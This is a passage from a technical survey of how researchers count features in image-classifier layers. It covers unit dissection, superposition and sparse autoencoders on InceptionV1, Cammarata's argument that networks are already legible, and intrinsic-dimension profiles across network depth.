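Matches look stronger when measured by balanced accuracy, which gives the object and everything else equal weight. Bau and colleagues tested a VGG-16 unit that matched "airplane" with a score of 0.09. The network was trained only on scene labels, such as "airfield" and "hangar", but a simple threshold on this unit separated ImageNet images of aircraft from those of other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. They also showed that switching off a few units can greatly impair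 recognition of a particular scene, so the network uses those units.

Both sides can be right, because a unit may be useful evidence for an object without being able to identify it alone, and a later layer can combine many such units. Gale and colleagues accept that some units respond to features that are more common in one class than in others, and that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a matter of terminology. The figure of 51 objects in conv5_3 is best read as the number of object labels whose labelled regions overlap with at least one unit's strong responses.

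The dispute matters more for the kinds of feature at each depth than for their total number. If a "bus" unit really responds to rows of windows, it still represents a feature, but it should be classed as a part or texture. Enough mistakes of this kind would make the share of object features in late layers look larger than it is.

The cut-off can also exclude good detectors. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) examines detectors built from directions instead of single units. Many of those that score below 0.04 still respond to one recognisable concept.

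More recent work puts more emphasis on checking labels. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues that methods which only generate a description can't establish whether a unit encodes the concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues go further by editing the labelled concept out of images and measuring how far the unit's activation falls. In their tests on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a picture of LINE's chosen concept activated the unit more than a control picture about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for CLIP-Dissect's. The rarity of a concept doesn't affect these comparisons, so they don't address the complaint about false alarms.

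Giving each unit only its best label is also a problem when the unit responds to several things. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes two alternatives. One divides a unit's activation range into five bands and explains each band separately. The other describes the unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts "dog" to two parts "cat". With labels like these, a layer could match more concepts than it has units.

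## Counting features when units are shared

If the superposition hypothesis is right and layers represent more features than they have units, any count based on single units misses features, and it may miss more at some depths than at others. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for the missing features, but they also set the maximum number that an autoencoder can find. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped bring the hypothesis to image classifiers, argued that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's confusing units.

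### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features, each either present (1) or absent (0). The units' activations can be negative. The layer gives each feature a direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0)
W₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
W₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. The next layer reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the products. A ReLU then sets negative results to zero.

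| Features present | Activations | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, because the ReLU removes the interference. Two features that occur together are each recovered at half strength. When all three occur together, they cancel out, and the layer's activations are the same as if none were present.

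The alternative is to give two features a unit each and drop the third. Say each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. The best constant guess for the dropped feature is *p*, which gives an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). With overlapping directions, the squared error is 1/2 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, so the average is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *p*³ × 3 = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³

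The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3. If each feature occurs in 1% of images, overlap cuts the error from 0.0099 to about 0.00015. If each occurs in half of the images, overlap raises it from 0.25 to 0.56. Superposition therefore reduces the error only when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

Elhage and colleagues let training determine each feature's direction. In one experiment, 20 artificial features of decreasing importance had to pass through five units. A linear network always kept the five most important features. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when every feature was always present, but kept more than five as the features became rarer. At first it stored some of the less important ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026)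 derives upper and lower bounds on the error of such networks for one family of activation functions. The bounds are tight when features are very rare.

The effect seems to disappear without sparsity. Bereska and colleagues limited the dimensions available to small transformers that sorted or reversed short sequences, tasks that probably use most of their features on every input. The networks settled at about 10 features for sorting and 12 for reversal. With fewer dimensions than that, performance collapsed, and the networks did not fit extra features into the dimensions they had.

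Directions can overlap much less in real layers than in the two-unit example. The three directions in that example overlap by 0.5, whereas two random directions typically overlap by about 0.13 in a layer of 64 units and 0.04 in a layer of 512. A wide layer could therefore hold many more features than units before interference became serious. The toy networks show that training can find such arrangements, but the researchers knew how many features there were because they had made them, and nobody has a complete list of the features in photographs.

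### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the activations alone. It approximates a layer's activations *x* as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one dictionary entry, each *f*(*x*) is that entry's strength (zero or positive) for this input, and *b* is a fixed offset. One half of the autoencoder computes the strengths with weighted sums and a ReLU, and the other half adds up the directions. In a convolutional layer, *x* holds the activations of all the units at one image position, so copies of a feature at different positions share one entry.

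Training adjusts the directions and strengths to reduce

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

where *x′* is the reconstruction. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input. The researcher chooses λ and the size of the dictionary, usually as a multiple of the number of units called the expansion factor.

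In the two-unit example, a dictionary of three entries could recover the three features exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (1/2, √3/2), which the autoencoder can write as one part *d₁* plus one part *d₂*, with a total strength of 2. A fourth entry pointing along (1/2, √3/2) would reproduce the same activations with a strength of 1, halving the penalty. The autoencoder can therefore lower its penalty by learning four entries even though the layer still has only three features, especially if features 1 and 2 often occur together.

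### The missing curve detectors

In the manual census of InceptionV1, the curve family in mixed3b seemed to have no units for some angles. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same five early layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Training used ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favoring positions with strong activations, and processed about five billion sets of activations.

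Some of the entries for mixed3b closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to curves at angles in the gaps between those detectors. Gorton checked this with artificial drawings of curves that varied in angle and radius, as earlier researchers had done for the units.

The autoencoders also split up units that had been hard to describe. One conv2d1 unit, which the census had left unclassified, contributed to entries for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A mixed3b unit that responded most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a detector for the edge of fur.

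One unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three entries, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the entry for both orientations was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ rose, that entry's highest activation fell and those of the two single-orientation entries rose. This supports the idea that the unit represents two features, but it also shows that the list of features depends on λ.

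| Layer | Units in the layer | Part analysed | Expansion factor | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | All units | 2× | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | All units | 4× | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | All units | 4× | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 3 × 3 branch | 8× | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 5 × 5 branch | 8× | 0.0000035 |

Gorton chose the expansion factors, so their fourfold increase between conv2d0 and mixed3b doesn't show that the number of features per unit quadruples. The autoencoder for conv2d0 has 128 entries, but would have had 512 with the factor used for mixed3b. Gorton presents the work as a set of examples from an early study and doesn't estimate how many features any layer has.

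The new curve detectors don't prove that mixed3b has more features than units, either. They come from a branch with 96 units, which can represent up to 96 features in directions at right angles to one another. If some of those features didn't line up with single units, an autoencoder could find features that no unit showed, even without superposition. Evidence of a surplus would require finding more than 96 distinct features in that branch.

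### Autoencoders in the later layers

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applies sparse autoencoders to the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. These autoencoders keep the 32 strongest entries at each position and set the rest to zero, with no penalty on strength, much as Makhzani and Frey did for digits. The experimenter chooses both the number of entries kept and the expansion factor, which was 16 in every layer. A layer of 512 units would therefore get 8,192 entries, with 32 in use at a time.

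The kinds of feature change with depth. In the 5 × 5 branches, Bozoukov found complex geometric shapes in mixed4a and animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b. Mixed4c had both poses and more general animal features, and mixed4d and mixed4e had features for particular species. Color features in mixed4d relied heavily on the 1 × 1 branch.

One chain of features shows how specialised the later layers become. Entries for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed an entry for animal faces in mixed4c. That entry feeds three in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. Bozoukov gives examples like this but does not classify every entry, so the study supports the textbook order without giving a number for any layer. In an earlier exploration that Bozoukov cites, Gorton found interpretable entries even in mixed5b, whose units had produced mostly meaningless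 pictures.

### Why a bigger dictionary finds more

Feature splitting is the simplest reason that the feature count can depend on dictionary size. An autoencoder with a small dictionary may have one entry for boundaries, while one with a larger dictionary may have separate entries for boundaries with fur, with hair and with grass. Each entry may be easy to recognise, so inspecting the entries won't reveal which dictionary has the right number.

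Bereska and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They tested whether the count stops growing, using networks with 64 hidden units on an artificial task with a limited number of meaningful features. Their dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 entries. With the penalty λ at 0.1 or somewhat higher, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ at 0.01, it was still rising at the largest size, and with λ at 10 the features vanished. The count can therefore level off, but the experimenter has to choose a suitable penalty, and for photographs there is no known count to check the result against.

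Dead entries have the opposite effect on the count. They never activate, or hardly ever do, so they add to the size of the dictionary but describe nothing in the layer. Bozoukov cites a language-model autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million entries were alive, and notes that the dead share can reach 90%. Gorton's preference for strong activations seemed to reduce that share, and Bozoukov made each autoencoder's encoder and decoder share weights for the same purpose. Counting only live entries makes the total depend on how well these techniques work and on the activation rate below which the researcher calls an entry dead.

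Continuous families raise a different problem, because they may have no correct number of features. The Distill article *curve detectors* notes that the response of a curve unit in mixed3b fades gradually as the curve rotates. A direction halfway between two neighbouring units would therefore respond best to an angle halfway between theirs, and some of the "missing" detectors could be such directions.

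The number of features counted in a layer can depend on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. For example, two units can represent a curve's angle θ by the activations (cos θ, sin θ), which move round a circle as the curve turns. If the autoencoder can use only one dictionary entry at a time, its worst reconstruction error is 38% of the length of the activations with eight evenly spaced entries, 20% with 16, and 10% with 32. Each doubling of the dictionary roughly halves the error, and every entry detects curves at its own angle, but the layer still has only two units and two independent directions. One could report two features, 32, or a single feature family.

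### Counting entries by how much the layer uses them

The "effective features" that Bereska and colleagues counted in digit classifiers are an attempt to reduce these problems. Each entry's share *p* is its total activation over all the inputs, divided by the total for the whole dictionary. The effective count is

F = e^H, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If one of four entries has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, *F* is about 2.6 instead of 4. Dead entries add nothing, and rare ones add little. Dividing *F* by the number of units gives the effective features per unit, and Bereska and colleagues define superposition as a ratio above one.

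In a test of the measure on 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into five units, the effective counts from autoencoders correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with reference values calculated from the networks' own weights. The measure tracks differences in superposition well, at least on these toy networks.

This measure is less suitable as a count of everything a layer has learned. In the paper's own example, a network could use 1,000 interpretable features and still have only 50 effective ones if most of them seldom activate. A classifier that recognises a rare bird needs a feature that almost never activates, and that feature would add almost nothing to the count.

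The layer-by-layer results for photographs come from ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and show how adversarial training changed the number of effective features at each depth. Early layers lost up to half of their effective features, middle layers changed little, and late layers up to quadrupled their count. When the network was cut to a quarter of its width, the late gains disappeared and the early losses became smaller. The number of effective features at a given depth therefore depends on training as well as architecture, and late layers seem able to add many more if they are wide enough. These ratios are relative to each layer's own baseline, so they don't show whether late layers end up with more features than early ones.

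The paper reports a plain count by depth for one network, the small language model Pythia-70M. The number of effective features rose in the early layers, fell through the middle, rose again and fell at the end. Gorton, Bozoukov, and Bereska and colleagues report no equivalent count for an image classifier.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata disputes the assumption behind all this work, that units need untangling. Cammarata argues that faults in InceptionV1's architecture make its late layers illegible, and that weak tools for looking at those layers make the problem worse. Cammarata also rejects the two best-known pieces of evidence for superposition in that network.

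The more famous of the two units responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata re-examined it. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so images synthesised to raise a unit's activation tend to contain whiskers and fur whether or not the activation depends on them. Cammarata constrained the synthesis to stay close to the activations that real photographs produce. He also looked for images that lower the unit's total as far as possible. V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat, raised the total, while round things such as balls and wheels lowered it.

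On this reading, the unit has one feature, a V shape, and naming it after objects was a mistake. The images that lower the unit's total help identify that feature, but they don't add a second feature that later layers can use, because InceptionV1's ReLU turns every negative total into zero.

The other piece of evidence was a circuit from *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog units. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated units, from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which later layers recover a feature stored this way. According to 高, the supposed dog units respond to symmetrical things that face the camera, including many cars.

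The argument about architecture rests on a comparison between a retrained InceptionV1 and ConvNeXt, described in DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026). The two networks used the same training data and a similar number of parameters. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. InceptionV1 lacks them. In ConvNeXt's last layer, 99–100% of units were easy to interpret, whereas the original researchers had found almost none in InceptionV1's. The networks differ in more than their residual connections, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause, but it does show that late layers can be made easier to interpret without adding parameters.

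Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The units in the small versions were still broadly interpretable, but they represented coarser concepts. A small network might have one unit for cars, where a large one had separate units for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated features in the same unit when they run short of units, which should have affected the small versions most.

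In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut InceptionV1's mixed3b layer from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Because the network had no residual connections, information could not bypass the narrow layer. All ten units were reportedly interpretable. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing the ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two others divided the circles between them.

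The essay proposes that units come to respond to an odd assortment of things through "recursive generalization", in which a unit's responses branch out like a tree during training. In 高's example, a unit first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things, a dog in a field of flowers, and finally broccoli. Rapeseed and broccoli seem unrelated unless one knows the steps between them.

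The essay also raises this suspicion about autoencoders. According to 高, Cammarata found that dictionary entries responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original units did, which would mean that the autoencoders had made the features less specific. In Gorton's examples, the entries respond to a narrower range than the units they came from. But those examples were chosen to show what autoencoders can do, so they don't establish what a typical entry is like.

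### How strong the evidence is

The ten-unit test doesn't clearly distinguish the two theories, because superposition doesn't predict that a network will pack in features however much they interfere. In the toy networks, features shared dimensions only when they were rare enough for the interference to be tolerable. Two random directions overlap by about 0.05 in a layer of 480 units and by about 0.32 in a layer of ten. A single curve detector in the original mixed3b is active at about 11% of image positions, and many other features are active at the same time. Merging the features into broad categories may therefore have been the best option under either theory. A cut to 240 or 120 units would be a better test.

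The 300-fold range of sizes is better evidence because it includes milder shortages. Even so, a layer of legible units could hold more features in combinations of units. Cammarata has acknowledged that how much combinations matter is still an open question, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

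The number of features also depends on what counts as one. A unit that responds to yellow flowers and to things associated with them can be described as having one feature that developed from yellow flowers, or five separate features, and the same images would activate it either way. Cammarata acknowledges that the proportion of units with a single feature varies with where one draws this line and how many weak activations one includes. He considers the exact proportion less important than why features share a unit, but a feature count depends on that proportion.

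MIT Technology Review also gathered objections from three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it would mislead the public about the state of the field, since researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. These objections concern the prospects for understanding large language models and don't address the V shape or the ConvNeXt comparison.

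Later studies of language models, from November 2026, partly supported Cammarata. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper co-written by Cammarata, found that most units in one such model had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, though some were truly polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a unit adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One of their units adds "John" in response to both a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This unit has two features when judged by its inputs but only one when judged by its effect. In the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

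Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both sides could be partly right. Networks with residual connections have a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors expects something like superposition in this running total, where the pressure to save space is greatest, but not in the units that do the computing, where interference would cause too much noise. The argument is about transformers, but if it also applies to ConvNeXt, residual connections may have made the units legible partly by letting the running total hold the overlapping features. Counting features in the units would then give a different number from counting them in the running total at the same depth.

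### What each view implies about depth

Under superposition, a layer has more features than units, and the number of features per unit probably rises with depth. Late features, such as palm trees, occur in far fewer photographs than early ones, such as edges, which makes them better candidates for sharing units. Late layers also tend to be wider, which leaves room for more directions that barely overlap. A count of interpretable units should therefore fall furthest short in late layers, where features are most specialised. InceptionV1 fits this pattern, as its units become more confusing in later layers.

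If Cammarata is right, the number of features stays close to the number of units, so the designer largely determines how it changes with depth by choosing the width of each layer. It would rise from about 64 in conv2d0 to about 480 in mixed3b because the number of units does. A narrower layer at the same depth would have fewer and broader features. The confusing units in late layers would reflect poor training, and the number of legible units should stay high through the last layer of a well-designed network, as it did in ConvNeXt.

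Narrowing one layer in small steps and counting its features each time with the same method would help to separate the two views. Under superposition, the count should hold steady for a while as the units become harder to interpret, whereas under Cammarata's account it should fall with the width while the units stay interpretable. Widening a layer is less informative because any extra concepts its units match, as in Zhou and colleagues' wider AlexNet, could be new features or ones that previously shared units.

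## What the dimension of a layer's activations says about its features

Researchers can avoid the dispute over superposition by measuring how many dimensions a layer's activations occupy as the image changes, rather than studying individual units. This method needs no labelled concepts or dictionary. In ImageNet classifiers, one such measure rises through the early layers and then falls. But the number of dimensions is not the number of features, and the early rise may be an artefact of how researchers estimate dimension.

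### Linear and intrinsic dimension

A layer's activations for one image form a point, so a set of images gives a cloud of points. Centring the cloud moves its average to zero. The linear dimension is the number of perpendicular directions needed to contain the centred cloud. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

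Real activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so researchers usually count only the directions needed to reach some share of the total variance, such as 90%. The count can also depend on how many units and images they sample. *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons* (2016) therefore fits curves to PCA estimates from samples of increasing size and extrapolates to the limit. In a VGG network, it finds different limits for the last convolutional layer and each of the first two fully connected layers.

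The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary locally. A rolled-up sheet of paper has a linear dimension of three, because the roll extends in all three dimensions of space, but an intrinsic dimension of two, because an ant on the paper can move in only two independent directions.

The usual way to estimate it comes from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. Their method, TwoNN, uses only each point's two nearest neighbours:

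1. For each image, find the distances *r₁* and *r₂* from its point to the nearest and second-nearest points.
2. Calculate the ratio μ = *r₂*/*r₁*.
3. Sort the ratios, and let *F*(μ) be the share of images with a ratio of μ or less.
4. Find the dimension *d* that best fits all the ratios, using

d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ

The formula follows from how volume grows with distance. In *d* dimensions, a ball with 1/μ times the radius has 1/μ^*d* times the volume. If points are spread evenly around an image, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that extends to the second-nearest. The chance that it is closer than *r₂*/μ is therefore 1/μ^*d*, which is also the share of images whose ratio exceeds μ.

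Setting *F* to one half gives a quick estimate. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) shows that the formula then becomes log 2 / log μ, where μ is the median ratio. If the second neighbour is typically 7.2% farther away than the first, the dimension is log 2 / log 1.072, or about 10. If it is only 0.7% farther, the dimension is about 100. High estimates therefore depend on very small differences in distance.

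TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2.01 for 2,500 points on a rolled-up sheet. It can be less reliable on data with extreme values. For one such 20-dimensional dataset, it gave 6 with all the points and 22 after Facco and colleagues dropped the largest 10% of the ratios, a step they then made standard.

High dimensions are also hard to estimate from a limited number of images. Magai (2023), in *Deep neural networks architectures from the perspective of manifold learning*, tested TwoNN on synthetic images from a generator with a known number of free inputs. The true dimension cannot exceed that number. The estimate was 20 with 16 free inputs, 38 with 64 and 36 with 96.

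### Why dimension is not a feature count

Four imaginary layers show how far dimension can depart from the number of features.

| What the layer represents | Features | Linear dimension | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on-or-off features, one unit each, with exactly one present in any image | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten independent features of continuously varying strength, one unit each | 10 | 10 | 10 |
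| The angle of a curve, given by two units as (cos θ, sin θ) | 1 family | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 features of varying strength, one unit each, with 20 present in any image | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |

In the first layer, the ten activations always add up to 1, so they can vary in at most nine directions. The intrinsic dimension is zero because the activations can only be at ten isolated points. In a real classifier, images with the same feature would have similar but not identical activations, and TwoNN would mostly measure the variation within each group of images.

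The last layer is probably the most realistic. Its intrinsic dimension reflects how many features vary at once around a typical image, not how many the layer has learned. If the 1,000 features shared 100 units, the linear dimension would be at most 100, so it would also undercount them. Neither measure can therefore reveal superposition by itself.

Copies of a feature at different positions make layers harder to compare. Most studies treat all the values in a convolutional layer for an image as one point. A single edge detector applied at 100 positions can then add as many as 100 dimensions, because edges can appear independently in different parts of the image.

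### The rise and fall in ImageNet classifiers

The best-known measurements of dimension by depth come from Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. They applied TwoNN to 14 ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. They estimated the dimension separately for each of the seven largest ImageNet classes, using 500 images per class, and averaged the results. The averages therefore describe variation among images of the same kind of object.

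In the VGG networks and ResNets, the dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about 20–40% of the way through the network, then fell steadily. It rose less in AlexNet. Ansuini and colleagues used about 2,000 images from all the classes to estimate the dimension of the last hidden layer, which has between 512 and 4,096 units depending on the network. Their estimates ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to 25 in AlexNet. They treat estimates above about 20 as lower limits, so the height of the peak is much less certain than the values at the end.

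The changing size of the layers doesn't explain the profile. In VGG-16, the dimension kept rising after the number of values per layer had begun to fall, and in an untrained copy the profile was almost flat. Magai gave every block of several convolutional networks 128 channels and averaged each channel over all positions, which removes the effect of copies of a feature at different positions. The dimension still rose and fell on CIFAR-10. Magai also used a different estimator, which finds the dimension *d* from the total length of the shortest tree that connects *n* points. This length grows roughly as *n*^((*d*−1)/*d*).

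In VGG-16's last hidden layer, the intrinsic dimension was about 18, but covering 90% of the variance took about 200 PCA directions. The PCA profile was much the same before and after training. To check that the gap came from curvature, Ansuini and colleagues generated artificial points with the same averages and pairwise correlations as the real activations but no other structure. TwoNN gave a dimension about a hundred times higher for these points than for the real activations, so the real activations must lie on a strongly curved surface.

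A later study, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), repeated the measurement on ResNet-152 with 90,000 images from 300 classes. Of the layers it sampled, layer 34 had the highest dimension, and the output had a dimension of about 20. In the untrained network, the dimension fell from 45 after the first convolution to 18. The peak formed within the first 13 of 90 passes through the training data, and most of the remaining training lowered the dimension of the later layers.

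*Pre-processing and Compression* (2024) reports that, across datasets and networks, the highest dimension in any layer correlates strongly with the dimension of the raw images. This correlation doesn't establish whether the peak measures the number of learned features. More varied images would plausibly raise the peak if it did, but they would also raise it if the network merely preserved the variation in its input.

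The fall in dimension seems to depend on what the network learns to do. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on digits with randomly shuffled labels, it memorised every training label, but the dimension grew in the second half of the network instead of falling. Networks trained to generate images have to reproduce variation that a classifier can discard, and *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* found that their output had about the same dimension as their input.

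Among the 14 ImageNet classifiers, those with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer made fewer errors on new images (r = 0.94 between dimension and error). But in ResNet-152, the output dimension for single classes ranged from 13 to 29 and had very little correlation with how accurately the network recognised them.

Ansuini and colleagues suggest a minimum for the output dimension. A layer with *d* binary features can distinguish at most 2^*d* classes, so 1,000 classes would need a dimension of about 10, close to the observed values. However, this assumes that the layer encodes classes with binary features. A thousand isolated points, one for each class, would also separate all the classes, and their intrinsic dimension would be zero.

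### Brightness, contrast and the early rise

The estimated dimension may rise because a few strong kinds of variation that don't help classification dominate the input. For example, two photographs of the same dog can have very different pixel values because one is brighter. If early layers remove such differences, other kinds of variation start to determine which images are neighbours, and the estimate rises.

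Ansuini and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits, for which a small convolutional network had shown no early rise in dimension. They added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for every pixel and up to 100 times the normal range. The estimated dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered digits still reached about 98% accuracy, and the dimension of its activations rose and then fell across the layers, as in the ImageNet networks.

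The experiment shows that removing brightness can produce a rise, but not that it causes the rise in ImageNet classifiers. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) looked for more direct evidence in VGG-16. They took 250 units from each layer and measured how much each unit's activation revealed about the brightness, contrast and edges in its receptive field.

Information about brightness fell throughout the network, and training caused a large loss in the first layer. Random filters often have mostly positive or mostly negative weights, so they respond to overall brightness, whereas the weights of trained filters tend to cancel out. Information about contrast rose until the third convolutional layer and then dropped below its level in an untrained network. Information about the angles of edges and corners peaked in the fifth convolutional layer.

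Muratore and colleagues also kept the trained weights up to a given layer and randomized all the later ones. Contrast information then kept rising through the random convolutional layers, so the loss of contrast information in the normal network results from training. Brightness fits the proposed explanation better than contrast, because units were still gaining contrast information in the first few layers, where the dimension was already rising. The measurements cover only single units, so combinations of units could still hold some of the information that single units lose.

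The same study found a similar profile in the visual cortex of rats. It used recordings from four areas, with 131 to 260 neurons in each, taken while anaesthetised rats were shown 38 views of each of ten objects. The dimension was lowest in the first area, V1, highest in the third, LI, and somewhat lower in the last, LL. Earlier work had found that neurons along this pathway carry less and less information about brightness and contrast. The parallel with classifiers is suggestive, but it rests on four areas, and the final drop was much smaller in rats.

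### The case against the rise

Mathematically, the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove this for any layer *f* that has a fixed limit *K* on how much it can stretch distances:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖

Convolutions, ReLU, pooling and the other standard parts of an image classifier all have a limit *K* on how much they can stretch distances. The proof compares small balls around a point before and after the layer *f*. Everything within a distance *r* of *x* ends up within *K·r* of *f(x)*, so the new ball contains at least as much of the data as the old one. As *r* approaches zero, the amount of data in a ball shrinks roughly as *r*^*d*, where *d* is the dimension, and the constant *K* does not affect *d*. The layer can therefore flatten or merge directions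 but cannot create new ones.

TwoNN's estimates rise where the true dimension must stay the same or fall, so even their order is wrong. Schulte and Rügamer found the same contradiction when they measured ImageNet classes separately. TwoNN tends to underestimate high dimensions, but if it did so consistently across layers, its estimates would still show where the dimension rises and falls.

Cagnetta and colleagues had already described how such a rise could occur. Multiplying one coordinate of a many-dimensional cloud by a large factor stretches the cloud so much that it looks one-dimensional. A layer that shrinks this coordinate again lets the estimator detect the other dimensions, which were already there. Essentially the same effect occurred with the brightened digits. Random brightness adds a direction to the data, so the true dimension should have risen slightly, but the estimate fell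 by ten.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that the dimension fell steadily with depth, with no rise, in a convolutional network trained on the Random Hierarchy Model, artificial data in which class labels expand step by step into strings of symbols. They estimated the dimension from how quickly the average distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the sample grows. They attribute the result to the absence of irrelevant directions that could hide the others. The fall also fits their finding that successive layers stop distinguishing synonyms. But a finite set of strings has a true dimension of zero in every layer, so their estimates describe only how the points spread out at the scale of the sample.

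Measuring at that scale is defensible. Facco and colleagues argue that a useful estimate should count only the directions with substantial variation. A large molecule, for example, can in principle move in three directions for every atom, but most of these movements are tiny. On this view, the early rise reflects a real change in which directions matter at the scale of the sample, even though no layer adds a dimension. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) takes a similar position, accepting the theorem and using the curves to study the geometry of the activations.

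Schulte and Rügamer propose that the curves mainly track how evenly the variance is spread across linear directions. They measured this with an entropy, which is low when a few directions hold most of the variance and high when many directions share it. In convolutional networks and vision transformers, the entropy followed a very similar path to the estimated dimension. This is hard to reconcile with the PCA profile in VGG-16, which barely changed with training, although the entropy used the whole distribution of variance and the PCA profile used a 90% cut-off.

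The brightness explanation and the criticism imply that the early rise is poor evidence for a growing number of features. An early layer can double the estimate by evening out the strength of variations already present in the pixels. The later fall is consistent with the theorem, but it could also happen because variance becomes concentrated in fewer directions while the true dimension stays the same.

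### Late layers that compress without improving accuracy

Some late layers reduce the dimension without making the classes much easier to tell apart. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) describes this in a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers, a VGG-19 and a ResNet-34, all trained on CIFAR-10. Linear probes on the activations reached most of the network's final accuracy well before the last layer. The paper calls the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

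Within the tunnel, probe accuracy hardly improved, but the numerical rank of the activations, a measure of their linear dimension, fell to about ten, the number of classes. The pattern was less regular in ResNet-34, where the rank rose suddenly at the 29th layer. According to *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026), the division between extractor and tunnel appears early in training and depends on the network's capacity relative to the difficulty of the task.

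We would expect a rank of about ten if the images of each class were gathering around a single point. Ten such points have a linear dimension of nine after centring and an intrinsic dimension of zero, as in the first imaginary layer. Magai found that the intrinsic dimension of the network's final output moved towards zero during training as accuracy improved. At this stage, the dimension reflects the number of classes more than the features the network used to recognise them.

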